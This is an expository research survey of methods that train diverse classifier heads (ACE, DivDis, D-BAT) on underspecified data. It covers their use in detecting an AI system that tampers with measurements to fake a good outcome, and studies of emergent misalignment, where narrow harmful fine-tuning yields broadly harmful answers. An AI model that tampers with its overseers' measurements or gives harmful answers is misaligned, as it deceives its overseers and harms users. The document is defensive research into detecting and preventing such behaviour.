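With $k = 1$, ACE selects the cow on sand for the first kind of conflict and the camel on grass for the second. It trains head 1 to label the cow on sand "camel" and the camel on grass "cow", which follows the ground rule, and trains head 2 to give the opposite labels, which follows the animal rule. The small initial difference between the heads decides which head learns which rule. ACE does not push the heads apart on the two unambiguous photographs, but D-BAT would.

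The ACE loss also penalizes uncertain answers. A head that answers 50/50 on the mixed photographs incurs a loss of 0.69 for each photograph selected, whereas the mutual information in DivDis does not penalize such answers. Daniels and colleagues argue that this penalty moves the decision boundary into sparse regions between clusters of inputs, where they expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie.

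Daniels and colleagues also prove that a pair of heads computing the two true rules gets the lowest possible loss whenever the lower bound doesn't exceed the true mix rate. If the bound is too high, ACE runs out of real conflicts and forces the heads to disagree on inputs where both rules give the same answer. The guarantee of lowest loss is necessary, but it doesn't identify the right pair because many other pairs may also reach the minimum. They concede that the same is true of ordinary training.

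### Results on fully correlated data

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six fully correlated datasets: a two-dimensional toy problem, two sets of joined images, Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of MultiNLI with entailment and neutral merged into one class. They tested five mix rates from 0.1 to 1 and scored each pair of heads on both rules, such as bird and background, using the test labels to match heads to rules.

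DivDis and D-BAT again had their best results at the mix rates that suit their losses, 0.5 and 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 but got worse as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat them at 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. So the user still has to know roughly how often the rules conflict, though an underestimate is safer than an overestimate. On the three realistic datasets, including MultiNLI, ACE with the higher bound had about the best worst-group accuracy throughout.

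MultiNLI also needed a change to the loss. At a mix rate of 0.5, contradictions without negation make up 47% of the unlabeled pairs, and negated pairs that are not contradictions make up only 3%. A batch of 64 would contain about two of these negated pairs, far fewer than the 16 that an even split requires. Daniels and colleagues therefore ranked both kinds of conflict in one list for the three imbalanced datasets, which had a large effect on accuracy.

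Looking at both heads can provide evidence that the members follow distinct rules. On ordinary Waterbirds, whose training data contains some counterexamples, Daniels and colleagues measured how well the methods recovered both the background rule and the bird rule.

| Method, ordinary Waterbirds | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
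| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and ACE find similarly good bird classifiers. But only ACE also has a head that nearly always tracks the background, so its two heads correspond to two recognizable rules. The other DivDis head follows some mixture. (D-BAT did much better when its first model got the true background labels, at 89.6% on birds, probably because a clean background classifier is a better thing to disagree with.)

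All of these experiments used two heads on one shared backbone, a ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. Training appears to have updated the backbone. Daniels and colleagues gave D-BAT separate backbones because it has to hold one model fixed while the next one trains, and separate backbones would be unnecessary if training left them unchanged.

ACE might work less well on a frozen backbone, because it amplifies existing differences between heads. Two linear heads trained to convergence on the same frozen features are almost identical. If they were exactly identical, ACE would select the same inputs for both kinds of conflict and train each head toward both answers at once. Different starting weights and an early disagreement loss may be enough to prevent this, but the experiments don't test whether they are.

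Daniels and colleagues also disagree with Lee and colleagues about tuning. On ordinary Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out data resembling the training set was a good guide for setting DivDis's weights. Under complete correlation, a pure shortcut classifier scores perfectly on such data, and Daniels and colleagues found no relationship between validation loss on this data and DivDis's test accuracy. They instead choose settings by the total validation loss, including the disagreement term. For ACE, this loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly, and computing it needed no test labels. Their procedure for choosing the lower bound is less reliable, since they set its threshold knowing the true mix rate.

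### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a task closer to supervising language models. An AI system acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. In one benchmark, the outcome is whether a diamond is still in its vault. The system may tamper with the measurements so that they show a diamond when it is gone. If the measurements are always accurate in training, the labels fit both "there is a diamond" and "the measurements show a diamond", so a detector can learn either.

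Asking a capable chatbot might not settle whether the diamond is still there. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that prompts would tend to elicit what humans think about the diamond, because pretraining text contains plenty of human opinion but no cases where answering correctly required superhuman understanding.

Daniels and colleagues trained on trusted examples with labels and untrusted examples without them. They used two small language models, CodeGen-350M for the diamond task and Pythia-1B for a task built on generated stories. In these benchmarks the system never tampers when the outcome is good, so the measurements and the truth can conflict only when the measurements are positive and the truth is negative. They kept only the half of the ACE loss that covers this case. This also removes the need for selection labels, because the head that learns to answer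 "no" on the conflicting cases is the one that tracks the truth.

They scored each detector by its AUC for separating real positives from fake ones. Every measurement is positive in both groups, so a detector that follows the measurements perfectly can't separate them, and a high AUC is evidence of the other hypothesis rather than of better calibration. The best method overall reached 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. It trains a classifier to recognize contradictions among the measurements, a sign of failed tampering. ACE came within a point of it on the diamond task. On both tasks, ACE beat DivDis, and both methods beat two simpler baselines, a classifier trained only on the trusted examples and a direct prediction of the measurements.

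ACE did this without measurements from the untrusted examples, so it could still work against a system that never leaves contradictory measurements. However, about 10% of the positives in the untrusted data were fake, which closely matched the chosen bound of 0.1. Daniels and colleagues warn that the untrusted examples are also harder in general, so the heads can disagree for unrelated reasons.

### Disagreement between generated texts

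In all of these experiments the model picks a label. A chatbot's hypothesis shows up in the paragraphs it writes, and mutual information between labels has no direct equivalent for paragraphs. DivDis relies on a table of answer pairs, which has only nine cells for three-class MultiNLI. For 100-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the table would need a row for each of about $10^{470}$ possible answers.

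In a batch of 64 prompts, no answer would occur twice. Each answer from one model would be paired with exactly one answer from the other, so the estimated mutual information would be at its maximum, $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$, whatever the models had written.

One way around this is to keep the yes-or-no head and attach it to the language model's hidden states, the features it computes while reading a text. The head might decide whether an answer is harmful or a measurement is genuine. Daniels and colleagues tried this version. It fits the frozen-backbone setting well, since the heads could train on stored features. But it finds rival rules for judging text, and does not change the model that writes the text unless someone uses the heads to filter or reward its answers.

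Another option is to compare the probabilities that two members give to the next token. Developers already compute such divergences to keep models similar. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model being fine-tuned and the original. If the fine-tuning uses an adapter, computing the original's probabilities takes only one extra pass with the adapter switched off. Reversing the sign of the penalty would reward difference, much as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded late branches for departing from the original run.

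As with the divergence that Menet and colleagues measured, differences in wording count as much as differences in meaning. If one member gives "buy" a probability of 0.9 and "sell" 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 1.76, the same as if the words were "yes" and "sure". An unbounded reward for unlikely words could also make the text incoherent.

Using another language model as a judge avoids the wording problem. The judge labels each answer, for example as "harmful" or "harmless", and the DivDis or ACE loss can use these labels. Gradients can't pass through sampled text and a separate judge, so the members would have to learn from rewards instead, and every training step would need new answers and new judgments. Someone also has to choose in advance which distinction the judge labels, and a judge that labels only harmfulness won't detect that two members differ in whose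 interests they serve. The studies below use such judges, but only to measure the effects of fine-tuning.

### Narrow harmful data and the general rule

In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice in any one of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math.

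Such data is underspecified in the same way as the cow photographs. If a training set contains only bad medical advice, a narrow rule ("give bad advice about medicine") and a general one ("give harmful answers") fit it equally well.

Fine-tuning tends to find the general rule. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and co-workers explain this preference by showing that the general rule is more stable and needs a smaller change to the weights. Earlier work by the same group induced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights by training rank-1 adapters in a few layers, so almost the smallest possible change to a frozen network can express the general rule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same design, frozen base weights with adapters of rank 1 or 32, to test how robust the effect is.

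A toy model shows why a smaller change would favor the general rule. Let a model's harmfulness on a prompt be $b + c\,d$, where fine-tuning sets $b$ and $c$, and $d$ is a feature of the pretrained model that equals $a$ on medical prompts and 0 on unrelated ones. The training data requires $b + ac = 1$. Training from zero finds the smallest solution,

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + a^2}, \qquad c = \frac{a}{1 + a^2},$$

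so harmfulness on unrelated prompts is $1/(1+a^2)$. If the pretrained model marks medical prompts strongly, with $a = 3$, only 0.1 spills over. At $a = 1$ it is 0.5, and at $a = 0.1$ it is 0.99. The narrow rule, $b = 0$ and $c = 1/a$, fits the training data just as well at every value of $a$, but at $a = 0.1$ its weights are ten times as large. This is the preference for small weights that made the cow classifier follow the grass, and it agrees with the finding of Lovering and colleagues that the easier feature usually wins.

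At $a = 1$, the toy model learns a blend of the two rules, with more harm on prompts that resemble the training data. Real models behave similarly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on wrong career advice and tested it on 44 questions. The model generally gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data. It also gave them to questions about worldview and everyday relationships, but less often.

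Forgetting is a rival explanation, since any further training might wear away earlier safety training without teaching a harmful rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more. But the controls of Kaczér and colleagues suggest that forgetting is a small part of the effect. Models fine-tuned on correct answers in four domains gave misaligned answers to general questions at most 1.3% of the time, compared with 4% to 26% for models fine-tuned on harmful answers.

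### Is the narrow rule expressible?

Kaczér and colleagues' experiments show that the adapters can compute the narrow rule. If they could not, training would produce the general one by default. The researchers trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,400 harmful answers in one domain, then measured how often a judge rated the model's answers misaligned, both on general questions and on held-out questions from the same domain. They repeated the training with several safeguards, three of which appear below. Each cell gives the general rate, then the rate within the domain.

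| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data only | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| Divergence penalty | 0.4% / 25.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| Steering toward "evil" | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.8% / 6.2% |
| 5% selected benign data | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

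With 5% benign data, the model gives harmful answers in its domain as often as before and almost nowhere else. The same kind of adapter on the same frozen model can therefore compute this narrow rule, which still fits the harmful data, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

The benign examples are ordinary requests with helpful answers. They serve the same purpose as the 5% of Waterbirds photographs with the wrong background, because the general rule gets them wrong. In the toy model, they require $b = 0$ and leave only $c = 1/a$. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which models deliberately misaligned on other domains assigned much lower probability than aligned models did. They also removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned model incoherent. Benign examples drawn at random worked less well on the medical data, with 4.4% general misalignment, but didn't weaken the narrow rule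 either.

The divergence penalty also suppressed the general rule, but it suppressed much of the narrow one too. The toy model can explain this. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training prompts, where it measures the total change $b + ac$ without separating out the part that will spill over, so it shrinks both parts. A penalty computed on unrelated prompts would act on $b$ alone. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty also blocked harmless learning that contradicts the original model. On arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% and the penalized model at most 1%.

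Kaczér and colleagues note from Soligo and co-workers' results that, even when a penalty keeps misalignment narrow, a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to generalize again. The model can therefore express the narrow rule, and training with a suitable objective finds it, but ordinary training moves away from it.

Each figure in the table comes from one run, and the general rate is based on 24 prompts (eight questions in three formats). The large drops are convincing, but one-point differences between the safeguards are not.

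### Learning schedules do not find it either

Retraining a head on frozen features with a different seed yields the same head. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a different solution in fine-tuning by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes over training. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using cosine schedules with and without restarts and three cyclic schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the step size.

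They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the other. A large gap in alignment score would suggest that the better run had found a narrower rule. With 24 test questions, the largest gap was between 10 and 19 points, depending on the question set and the score. With 200 questions or more, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points. The better a run fit the financial advice, the more misaligned it was on other questions, with a correlation of up to 0.84 between training loss and alignment score.

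So the schedules produced nothing that counts as a second hypothesis. But the test covers one model and one dataset, and it detects only solutions that are better aligned on average. It would not distinguish two runs that were equally misaligned but on different questions.

Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activations on each test prompt to predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts, so the features of the pretrained model help determine where the general rule will show up. The fine-tuning data also matters, since different harmful datasets gave the same model different patterns.

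Fine-tuning also moved the activations for training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the change on each test prompt from the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts, and the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the true change. Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed more like them. This fits the toy model with a small $a$, where the model has little information to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

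### Adding or removing an internal direction

For the steering row in the table, Kaczér and colleagues recorded the model's activations when a prompt told it to be evil and when one told it to be helpful, and averaged the difference into one vector. They added this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the harmful trait, the weights need to shift less toward that trait to fit the training data.

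In the toy model, steering adds an amount $s$ during training, so the data requires $b + ac + s = 1$. If $s$ is 1, nothing is left to learn, and the model is harmless even on medical prompts once the vector is removed. The method should therefore suppress the narrow rule along with the general one, and it did on the legal, medical and security data. On code, the narrow rule remained at 51.3%, plausibly because an "evil" direction doesn't produce security holes by itself, so the adapter still had to learn them.

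Steering can also interfere with harmless training. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%.

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and deletes an unwanted direction from the activations during training. In the cow example, setting the background feature to zero changes the cow on grass from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, 0)$, so a head that starts at zero can only move along $(1, 0)$. It learns the animal rule and keeps it when the background feature is restored. The head could express this narrow rule all along, and ablation removes the shortcut it would otherwise learn. However, someone must first find the direction and recognize it as unwanted, and deleting it doesn't help if the intended rule depends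 on it too. For bad medical advice, both rules might well depend on a single "harmful" direction.

With a disagreement objective, nobody would need to identify the direction. One could train two adapters on the same bad medical advice and reward them for disagreeing on unrelated prompts. If the first learned to answer harmfully in general, the second could disagree only by answering the unrelated prompts harmlessly, as the benign examples taught. The reward would have to depend only on harmfulness, because otherwise two harmful adapters could earn it by phrasing their answers differently.
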